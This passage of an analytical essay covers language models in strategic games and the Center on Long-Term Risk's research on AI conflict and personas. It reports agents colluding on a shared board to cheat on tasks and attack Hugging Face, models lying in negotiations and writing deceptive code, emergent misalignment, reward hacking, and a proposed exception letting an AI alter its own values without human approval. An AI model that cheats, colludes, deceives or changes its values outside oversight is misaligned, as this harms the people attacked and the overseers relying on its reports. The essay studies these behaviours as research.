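| Payment contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The experiment measures whether the models reach the better equilibrium, which is again the problem of equilibrium selection. It doesn't test the theorem, which shows only that cooperation can be stable. Universal defection is also stable under every mechanism, so the theorem is compatible with any score between 0 and 1.

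Some of the details do bear on the theory of incentives. Tewolde and colleagues used a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 3 for a lone defector. In this game, the threat of permanent defection makes cooperation stable if the chance of another round is at least 50%. The researchers tried chances of 70%, 80% and 90%, and under repeated play the models cooperated about equally in all three cases, as the theory would suggest.

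The models' use of reputation fits the theory badly. Players have a reason to protect a good record only if it earns them better treatment. But the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. They also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, even though a reputation is then worth less. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* suggests, as one explanation, that a contract makes the new incentives explicit, while a record of past games has to be interpreted. It adds that the comparison covers only one or two versions of each mechanism, so other versions might rank differently.

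The selection results are the best evidence that incentives matter. Once the mechanisms were in place, the more cooperative models tended to earn more, so a market that rewarded success would favour them. This conclusion applies only to a population drawn from six fixed models and does not cover a new model trained to exploit them.

The mechanisms also left room for disagreement over who gets the gains. Under payment contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, which is possible because contracts can transfer payoffs between players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games.

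A mechanism can make conflict worse. Cobben and colleagues added descriptions of five mechanisms to their stories and tested them on six models. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each player worked best, raising the share of socially best choices by 31 percentage points. But in Chicken, binding agreements raised the crash rate from 6% to 38%, and non-binding messages raised it to 26%. Models often drove straight when told that the other side would swerve. They were following their incentives, and the crashes came from their beliefs about each other.

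### Programs that language models write

A language model can read another program's code and guess how the program will behave, though it usually can't supply the kind of proof that FairBot looks for. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how accurate these guesses are. They showed 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was replaced by a meaningless string. The strategies came from a public library, and nobody had written them to fool a reader.

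Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had one model, Kimi K2, write the programs for both players. In each of ten stages, each player submitted a program that could read the other's code, and the programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or a coin-collecting game like the one used to test LOLA. Before the next stage, each player saw the other's last program and could rewrite its own. The researchers gave the players one of three aims: to maximise their payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to do so with deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

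The aims changed how the programs behaved. Players allowed to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they made much use of code designed to mislead. But they did not earn much more than their opponents. In a simulated population where successful types spread, the plain payoff-maximisers took over in the coin game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest cooperators and a population of deceivers were both stable. All the players were the same model, so these differences came from the instructions and the game.

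This is only limited support for the theory of program equilibrium. The programs read their opponents' code much less after the first stage, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the players turned to simple variants of tit-for-tat. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the models' training data may have influenced these strategies, since the game has a large literature. They call the results approximate program equilibria, but the population analysis compared only three types of player, not every program that a player could submit.

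### Similar totals, different bargains

Negotiation tests add private information and free conversation. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) used cases from a business-school course to collect more than 25,000 negotiations between language models, along with 167 sessions involving students. Each case gives the two sides different priorities and a fallback if they fail to agree. Zhu and colleagues measured the two sides' combined gain over their fallbacks and how they divided it.

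At the end of the course, GPT-5 bargained with students over the price of a property. It took 60.3% of the gain in a balanced set of 68 successful negotiations. The students had extra coaching just before a second negotiation, over a job with seven issues to settle. They took 53.8% of the gain in a balanced set of 40, but that lead could easily be due to chance. The total gain in the property case was fixed, so that result shows only how the two sides divided it.

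Zhu and colleagues also compared 13 models. Deal rates ranged from 78.9% for ERNIE 4.5 to 96.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The models differed greatly in how often they lied, as judged by another language model, with rates of about 11% for Grok 4 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Incentives also affected lying. Several models lied much more when haggling over a single price, where claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. The rate for o4-mini rose from 6.4% in negotiations over several issues to 46.8% over price alone.

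*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that players can reach equal totals while behaving differently. Three players start with the same coloured chips but value most of the colours differently, so they can gain by trading. Qian and colleagues had 216 people play 144 games in groups of three, then repeated the games with groups of GPT-4o, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and groups of a program that updates its beliefs about the other players' values by Bayes' rule.

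In games with three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, while GPT-4o often offered more, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. The Bayesian program asked for more chips than it offered and was often refused, but achieved between 74% and 80% across the versions of the game. Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved only 42% to 45%.

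No group averaged more than 80% of the possible gain, which is consistent with a theorem that no bargaining procedure can guarantee all of it when people have private information and a reason to conceal it. The theorem does not predict whether a group will reach 45% or 80%, or how its members will divide the gain. Each group contained only one type of player, so the experiment can't show what happens when an agent that concedes readily meets one that asks for a lot. GPT-4o would probably lose much of its share against such an opponent, because its offers succeeded partly by giving away value.

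Both models were already old when Qian and colleagues published the study. The researchers had also tried two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose a valid trade.

### Reasoning about copies

Oesterheld and four co-authors studied how language models reason about Newcomb-like problems, including games against a near-copy. Their dataset, whose latest version dates from 2025, has two kinds of question. Some have an answer that every decision theorist would accept, such as what evidential decision theory recommends in a given case. Others ask what the agent should do where the theories disagree. The models differed considerably in the views they expressed, but those that did better on the first kind of question tended to favour evidential decision theory on the second. Anthropic found the same association when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7, according to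 *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*

If more capable models did converge on evidential decision theory, they might become easier to predict, but game theory's standard assumption that players choose independently would fit them less well. But a model's answers to questions about decision theory show what it endorses, and it may not act accordingly.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tests how nine models play a Prisoner's Dilemma when told how similar they are to their partner, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Each model made ten decisions at each level of similarity. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its decisions at a similarity of 80%, but in none at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random at every level.

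The models' written reasoning shows how they could disagree without making an arithmetical mistake. Suppose the similarity score is 60%. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. A model might take the score as the chance that its partner makes the same choice, and assume that the partner otherwise defects. It expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. If it instead assumes that the partner otherwise makes the opposite choice, it still expects 1.2 from cooperating but 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 from defecting, so it defects. A model that treats the partner's choice as independent of its own, as causal decision theory recommends, defects whatever the score. Different models used each of these approaches, although the second was rare.

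The rise in cooperation fits the theory of similar agents, but the models' responses to the scores do not, because the theory requires a score to be evidence about the partner's choice. The test used to calculate the score made little difference, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores based on random noise. Some models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Models that judged similarity themselves, by reading each other's reasoning, usually overestimated it. An opponent could easily exploit agents that cooperate on such weak evidence.

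### Agents that gave up their own runs

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's premises and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents had separate tasks and were not supposed to communicate, but they shared a message board. According to METR (2026), the agents used it for large collective projects to find ways of cheating that would work on any task.

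*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes behaviour that a theory of selfish agents would not predict. Progress on the agents' shared projects often required one agent to risk failing its own task so that the others could learn something. Agents pressed one another to volunteer, and several volunteers ended their runs early. Cotra reports that agents did not free ride, and they also helped with projects that did nothing for their own tasks.

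Suppose 100 agents each have a 50% chance of completing their task, and one can end its run to obtain information that raises everyone else's chance to 60%. If it does so, the expected number of successes rises from 50 to 99 × 0.6 = 59.4. But an agent that cares only about its own task should refuse, because its own chance would fall from 50% to zero and the others could not reward it after its run ended.

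The simplest explanation is that the agents shared a goal. If each valued the others' successes as much as its own, volunteering was an ordinary best response. The payoffs would then differ from the ones an observer would infer from the separate tasks.

Shared origin is another possible explanation. If 100 selfish copies could choose a rule before learning which of them would have to volunteer, they would still choose one that sacrifices a copy at random, because it raises each copy's chance of success from 50% to 59.4%. Once a selfish agent knows it is the volunteer, evidential decision theory gives it no reason to go ahead, since the benefit will go entirely to others. Functional decision theory might give it one, if the agent judges the rule as it would have looked before anyone knew who would volunteer.

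The agents may also have made no such calculation. Their behavior may instead have come from training, since companies train language models on human writing, which is full of teamwork and sacrifice, and then train them to be helpful. The pressure to volunteer struck Cotra as very human, which fits this explanation. Another possibility is that the agents placed little value on finishing their own runs and so gave up little.

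When an agent helps others with no benefit to its own task, a shared goal or a learned habit explains this more easily than a bargain between selfish copies does. But the incident had no control group, and agents with a common origin are also likely to have similar goals and habits. Researchers could distinguish these explanations in a harmless game by mixing models from different companies, telling only some agents that they are playing copies, and varying what an agent loses by volunteering. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* cites one relevant experiment, in which cooperation depended more on whether agents expected others to reason the same way than on whether they were the same model.

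The incident also shows how misleading the results of one-shot games can be. Recent models free ride in Tewolde and colleagues' public-goods game, where the instructions tell each player to maximise its own points. A developer who relied on that result would have expected the agents on the message board to let others do the work. Instead, the agents' cooperation helped them cheat and attack another company, so cooperation among AI agents is not always good for people.

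### Whether the differences will fade

The variation between models may show that strategic behaviour depends on an agent's internals, so that theory about incentives alone will always predict poorly. Or it may show that today's models reason badly about games, in which case the variation should shrink as they improve.

Some of the evidence supports the second interpretation. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was always better for it but still chose at random in order to stay unpredictable, while newer models took the better action. In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues gave the models software that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round. Several models had achieved significantly smaller joint gains than pairs of students, but none did with this software. The strongest models improved little, so the gap between models narrowed. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*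 similarly reports that more reasoning effort brought models' decisions closer to the paper's formal model.

Other differences between models show no sign of shrinking as models improve. Cobben and colleagues found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it made the socially best choice, and two advanced models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were at nearly opposite ends of the range in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Strong negotiators also varied widely in how often they lied. Tewolde cites two 2025 studies in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less, so models may also converge on an outcome that is bad for all of them as they improve.

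I think each interpretation is right about a different kind of problem. Better reasoning should remove plain mistakes, such as choosing an action that is certain to be worse. But it won't necessarily make two models value the same things, hold the same beliefs about an opponent, or favour the same equilibrium, and bargaining between capable agents depends on all of these. The evidence on stronger models is limited. Several of the models in the similarity experiment were small, cheap versions, and the finding about decision theory is about the views that models state.

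The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that cooperation in toy experiments is poor evidence about advanced agents. Current models are sensitive to wording, were probably trained on text about the classic games, and often pursue goals too weakly for "defection" to reveal a strategy. They may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Cobben and colleagues looked for such recognition in the written reasoning of ten models and found it in only 0.34% of cases, but their check could not detect a suspicion that a model did not write down.

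The Foundation instead proposes measuring particular properties, such as spite, trustworthiness and the ability to make credible promises, and testing how each affects the outcome of an interaction. Simulated games would still be useful for checking predictions about these effects. Behaviour in games may also carry over to some real work. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports a link between language models' behaviour in games and their performance in teams doing scientific tasks.

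Testing commitment races would require a different experiment from any of these, in which the models choose when to bind themselves and whether to look at an opponent's commitment first. The models would also need to pursue the same goal consistently when the prompt is reworded. Otherwise, a refusal to give way might reflect the prompt instead of the incentive to commit.

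## What has become of AI conflict research since 2020

In 2026 CLR began to test whether language models make rash commitments, as CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports. This is a first step towards an experiment on commitment races, and it came more than six years after Clifton's agenda. CLR's work in between is the most direct evidence about whether AI conflict research will follow the same course as agent foundations, because it requires no analogy between the two. It is also relevant to two of the possible causes of low uptake, lack of time and lack of a route to AI developers.

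### From learning agents to language models

In 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) hoped that developers would prevent clashes between separately trained agents by agreeing on parts of their design beforehand, as Clifton proposed that year. CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* describes this as a major theme of the year's work. CLR, which then had about ten full-time staff, set out to build a research field around bargaining between learning programs, using game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning. It planned to publish examples of the research it wanted, finish a software collection for such experiments and fund similar work by others. It also considered setting up a separate machine-learning laboratory or a university institute. Its staff gave talks at OpenAI and several research organisations, but the pandemic stopped them from holding workshops.

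By the end of 2021 CLR had better models of how conflicts start, but it conceded in *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* that its best ideas for preventing them were either indirect, such as doing more research, or too uncertain to put into practice yet. For example, an agent that gives way more readily avoids some wars but invites more threats. A developer who asked CLR for help then would probably have received no firm advice. Logical induction met a different obstacle, since engineers had no practical version of it to use.

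In 2022 CLR began evaluating language models and assessing particular remedies, including surrogate goals and ways to prevent commitment races. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) reports that its series of posts on when work to reduce AI conflict makes a difference "didn't get much engagement", and that CLR had not shared most of the year's research with the people it wanted to reach. CLR also had to cut its planned 2023 budget by 30% because of a funding shortfall, and staff took voluntary pay cuts.

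A year later Clifton, by then CLR's executive director, wrote that the organisation had built up "research debt". It had made progress on commitment races and on when safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) prevent conflict, but most of that work was still private. He planned to turn some of it into a manual for the people who oversee advanced AI systems. The manual would recommend SPIs and advise leaving difficult bargaining decisions to wiser successors.

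The manual was clearly intended for someone inside an AI company. But the summaries of it that CLR reported writing in 2025 were for fellow researchers and dealt with acausal trade, in which agents that cannot affect one another cooperate by reasoning about each other's choices.

CLR's next plan, Taylor's 2024 *Measurement Research Agenda*, was more experimental. It proposed to identify properties that make an AI system more likely to start or escalate a conflict, measure them in existing models, and find out which kinds of training produce them. These properties included spite, vengefulness, a tendency to make large threats and a taste for risk. Bargaining theory explains why a taste for risk matters. Suppose a system can settle for 50 or fight a war that leaves it with either 90 or nothing, with equal chances. War is worth 45 on average, so a system that is indifferent to risk settles,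 but one with a taste for risk may fight. Fearon had assumed that states have no taste for risk, and Taylor wanted to check whether the same is true of AI systems.

In one experiment under way, CLR's Maxime Riché trained a model to act selfishly in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and then tested it in games where a selfish player might benefit from cooperating. Cooperation in those games would suggest that the model had learned to pursue its own interests rather than simply to be uncooperative. The difference matters because payoffs can deter a self-interested model from fighting but may not deter one that is simply uncooperative.

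Taylor was unsure that findings about existing models would apply to much more powerful ones, since nobody can yet simulate a war between advanced AI systems well enough to check the predictions. She was more hopeful that the work would build skills and a research community than that it would produce usable measurements. She also thought CLR was fairly likely to make a major change of direction within a few years. CLR did so within about a year, and its website now marks the agenda as superseded.

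### A technique that AI companies investigated

*2025 Plans* (2025) committed most of CLR's research effort to language-model experiments that outsiders could easily follow. CLR wanted to build a reputation and working relationships with the wider safety community, the leading companies and government AI safety institutes, because many promising technical measures would have to reach AI systems through them. No document from either programme states more plainly that the researchers lacked a route to the people who build AI.

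CLR considered studying how models behave in long interactions with one another, which would have kept the new work close to bargaining. It also considered building AI assistants for research on strategy. It chose instead to study personas, bundles of traits that tend to occur together in a model. CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda* explains that researchers have no access to the future systems they worry about, and that no path to catastrophe stands out as especially likely. CLR therefore wanted research that would be informative in many scenarios.

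CLR researchers and outside collaborators trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user that it was insecure. The model's answers to unrelated questions then included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer-security class. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment, and a version of the work appeared in *Nature*, according to CLR's *Research* page. The results attracted much more attention than CLR's work on bargaining.

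Another CLR team developed a countermeasure called inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave it out when people use the model. In a toy test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training changes the model's general habits less.

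OpenAI and Anthropic both followed up the work on emergent misalignment, according to CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). Anthropic also found that inoculation prompting reduces the harm from reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training scores its work. Some of Anthropic's research was concurrent with CLR's, so Anthropic did not simply take the idea from CLR. Investigating the technique is also a smaller step than using it in a product.

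Developers investigated one line of CLR's work in 2025, but its bargaining theory had not got even that far. CLR was still drafting the policies on SPIs that it hoped to propose to AI companies, and it planned to turn them into practical requests in 2026.

Comparing inoculation prompting with SPIs is more informative than comparing CLR with MIRI, because CLR worked on both. Inoculation prompting addresses a fault that companies already find in their models, requires little more than an extra instruction in the training data, and can be tested with small experiments in an afternoon. SPIs are harder to test because they address a conflict that has not happened. But CLR also put fewer people into SPIs and kept more of that work private, which explains part of the difference in attention.

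### How far theory guided the experiments

CLR's change of direction partly resembles MIRI's turn towards engineering in 2017, as both organisations began with abstract theory, moved most of their effort elsewhere and left the theory to a small group. But MIRI's new work was largely secret and, by its leaders' own account, failed, while CLR's was public and other researchers built on it. CLR also did not give up its theory, and on its website it describes Clifton's 2020 agenda as still influential, especially on its work on SPIs.

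Some experiments tested hypotheses drawn from the theory. Spite can eliminate the range of bargains that both sides prefer to war, so the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) wanted to know how a model might become spiteful. One possible cause is training on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If two players divide 10 points, a player who takes a point from the opponent also gains one, so the training rewards selfishness and spite equally. CLR has studied whether models trained this way go on to harm others when they gain nothing by it, but it had not published the results by the time of its 2025 review.

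Emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting, however, do not obviously draw on game theory. They concern how a trait spreads from one kind of task to another, and researchers could have discovered both without knowing about commitment races. The Center on Long-Term Risk has also widened its concern beyond suffering caused by conflict to include traits such as sadism, which could lead a powerful system to cause suffering even without a conflict. In mid-2026 it decided to focus its persona research on malevolent personas.

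So the theory helped CLR decide which traits were dangerous, but had little to do with its most successful experiments. The same shift shows in CLR's 2026 summer programme, where six of the eight fellows worked on personas, one on SPIs and one on broad strategy. CLR has therefore turned away from bargaining theory as its main activity, though for a different reason from MIRI's. MIRI's leaders lost hope that their research would succeed in time, while CLR wanted to be useful to people who could act on its findings.

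### The case CLR wants to put to AI companies

CLR's remaining theorists now have a plan for reaching developers. In February 2026 they held a workshop on how AI companies could make safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) more likely. Outside participants told them the ideas needed more conceptual work and that CLR should look for unambiguously bad behaviour in current models. CLR rewrote its plans accordingly, and DiGiovanni (2026) published them in April as *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*.

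DiGiovanni concedes that AI systems advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will probably use SPIs without any help from CLR. The danger is that people or early AI systems will rule them out by mistake, which he calls lock-out. If there were an 80% chance that two such systems would use an SPI anyway, and advice from CLR raised this to 85%, the advice would prevent a quarter of the failures. That could matter a great deal if each failure meant a devastating war, but it would be harder to interest a company in this advice than in a remedy for a problem it is sure to face.

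Lock-out can happen through an ordinary-looking commitment. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource, and neither can verify what the other has done until later. The demands total 120%, so the successors clash. If their instructions also require them to answer any refusal with an all-out attack, they can't agree on a less destructive way to settle the dispute. The instructions could include the same 60% demand and still allow such an agreement.

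DiGiovanni points out that if a system promises to drop its demand when the other system has made an incompatible one, the other could exploit the promise, if it learned of it, by demanding more. Each system might therefore prefer an unconditional commitment, even though the promise might seem safer. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) would not require either side to soften its demand.

A safety rule can cause lock-out too. A company might forbid its AI from changing its own values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal to limit the damage from later threats. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI has no way to consult people, and thinks it would add very little risk. But the company would have to trust the AI to judge correctly whether it could consult anyone and whether its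 new goal was really a surrogate. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company might reasonably refuse to add such an exception.

The agenda proposes evaluations to test whether current models make such mistakes. Researchers would check whether a model recommends commitments that rule out SPIs, fails to suggest an SPI where one is clearly advisable, or makes an irreversible decision without first using the time and tools it has to learn more. They would also ask it factual questions, such as whether a given arrangement is an SPI, and check whether it treats disputed points in the theory as settled. DiGiovanni wants to start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents.

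CLR could show the results of these tests to a company's safety team. DiGiovanni admits that clear failures may occur in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and that results from current models may not apply to later ones. He also worries that developers might respond to the results by training a model to be wary of commitments in general, which might make it delay the commitments that make an SPI possible. He therefore wants to test for narrow failures of understanding and reasoning rather than judge a model's whole style of bargaining.

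Alongside the tests, CLR is preparing an argument for technical staff who make training and deployment decisions but may never have heard of open-source game theory. It intends to cite historical precedents such as single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, and to discuss how AI conflicts would differ. CLR would ask companies to keep SPIs possible where this takes little effort. Companies might, for example, include good explanations of SPIs in a model's training data or consult a checklist of decisions that could cause lock-out.

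MIRI had no comparable plan for getting its results used. A developer could add a few documents to its training data without understanding the theorems or waiting for someone to turn an ideal algorithm into a practical one. Unlike human feedback, the documents do not improve a company's product, but adding them takes so little effort that they may not need to. The exception to the rule about changing values is a much larger request, and the case for it depends on unsettled theory. CLR does not yet know, for instance, whether an agent must adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitment. If it must, a company that waited for a settled answer could be too late to give its agent one.

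CLR's theorists have also grown more critical of the academic theory they inherited. In 2026 CLR argued that common ways of thinking about bargaining, especially the assumption that agents play an equilibrium, hinder research on SPIs. It prefers to start from what agents believe and what they expect to follow from their choices. This makes the theory less idealised, but it also gives up the equilibrium assumption, which helped make game theory look like a safer foundation than MIRI's.

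### Delegating the theory to AI

The last part of the agenda is about preparing for AI systems to take over some of the research. DiGiovanni reports from informal experience that models in April 2026 were "mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs", even when he and his colleagues gave them substantial background. The models did help with some conceptual tasks, and he thought the number of these might soon grow quickly.

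This weakness slows the research and is a reason to doubt that AI systems will use SPIs without help. DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear whether general improvements in AI will bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. A system could excel at programming or mathematics and still misjudge why a rival would accept an SPI.

CLR is building a benchmark to find out which research tasks it can safely hand over to AI models. In one type of task, a model has to notice when a document confuses two meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs". This confusion is hard to spot in a long argument, and it matters because SPIs are defined by comparison with what you would have done without them. Other tasks ask a model to separate important objections from merely plausible ones, or to find and repair errors in theoretical claims. Some of the answers are results that CLR has never published,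 so a model can't have memorised them.

DiGiovanni says that a lack of data and software specific to SPIs could still hold up this kind of delegation, as could the difficulty of knowing which tasks AI systems do reliably when people can't check the answers quickly. A computer can check a proof that an AI system writes in Lean, but nobody has an equivalent check for the claim that an agent's demands would have been the same if its rival had refused to take part. To work more efficiently with AI assistants, CLR plans to collect examples of helpful exchanges with them and of arguments that look convincing but contain subtle mistakes. By default it will keep the benchmark private rather than offer it to companies for training, partly because better conceptual reasoning could also serve harmful purposes.

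Defenders of agent foundations also hope that AI will speed up their work. CLR's version of this hope is easier to assess because the benchmark should show whether models are getting better at the relevant tasks, though not whether they are improving fast enough. If AI systems can make binding commitments before they can reason well about SPIs, the assistants will be available too late to prevent the earliest mistakes.

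### Money, contacts and time

Research on cooperation between AI systems attracted substantial funding early on. In 2021 the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a non-profit, committed $15 million to establish the Cooperative AI Foundation. It also gave Carnegie Mellon University $3 million for a laboratory led by Vincent Conitzer. Together these sums would have paid for two to three and a half years of MIRI's work at its 2019–2023 spending rates. The grants are weak evidence of independent demand because the funder acted partly on CLR's recommendations. Three CLR employees then helped set up the foundation.

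The money helped create a setting in which people outside CLR study its questions. The foundation has since supported CLR's research on spite. The Cooperative AI Foundation's seminar series, *Fellows' Spotlight*, opened with a talk on when SPIs exist and how to make them possible in more games. The speaker, Nathaniel Sauerberg, is also the outside mentor of the summer fellow who worked on SPIs at CLR. AI conflict research is therefore less isolated than agent foundations was, but its work on SPIs still depends on a small group of people.

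The programme also had links to AI companies. The same funder put money into Anthropic in 2021, again partly on CLR's advice, and Kokotajlo, who had named the commitment race, left CLR for OpenAI in 2022. Neither link is evidence that a company used any result about bargaining. CLR's staff could talk to people at the companies years before they had anything specific to ask of them, which is partly why the research had no route into the companies.

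Lack of time is a less convincing explanation on its own. CLR has had more than six years since Clifton's agenda, while agent foundations was MIRI's main focus for about four. But few people worked on the theory for all of that time, and some of the most important left. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and Taylor, who became research director, left that August. When CLR asked donors for $400,000 for 2026, it listed new research posts for work on personas and on when it is safe to intervene, but none specifically for SPIs.

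By the summer of 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) described progress on SPIs as "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity". It announced a four-week online course for August, with an optional paid project afterwards, and said it planned to hire researchers for the agenda. CLR was short of people partly because it had chosen to put most of its effort into personas, work that drew the attention of AI companies. That attention may make it easier for CLR to interest the companies in SPIs. The earliest sign of success would be modest, such as a developer running one of CLR's evaluations on a new model or adding an explanation of SPIs to its training data.
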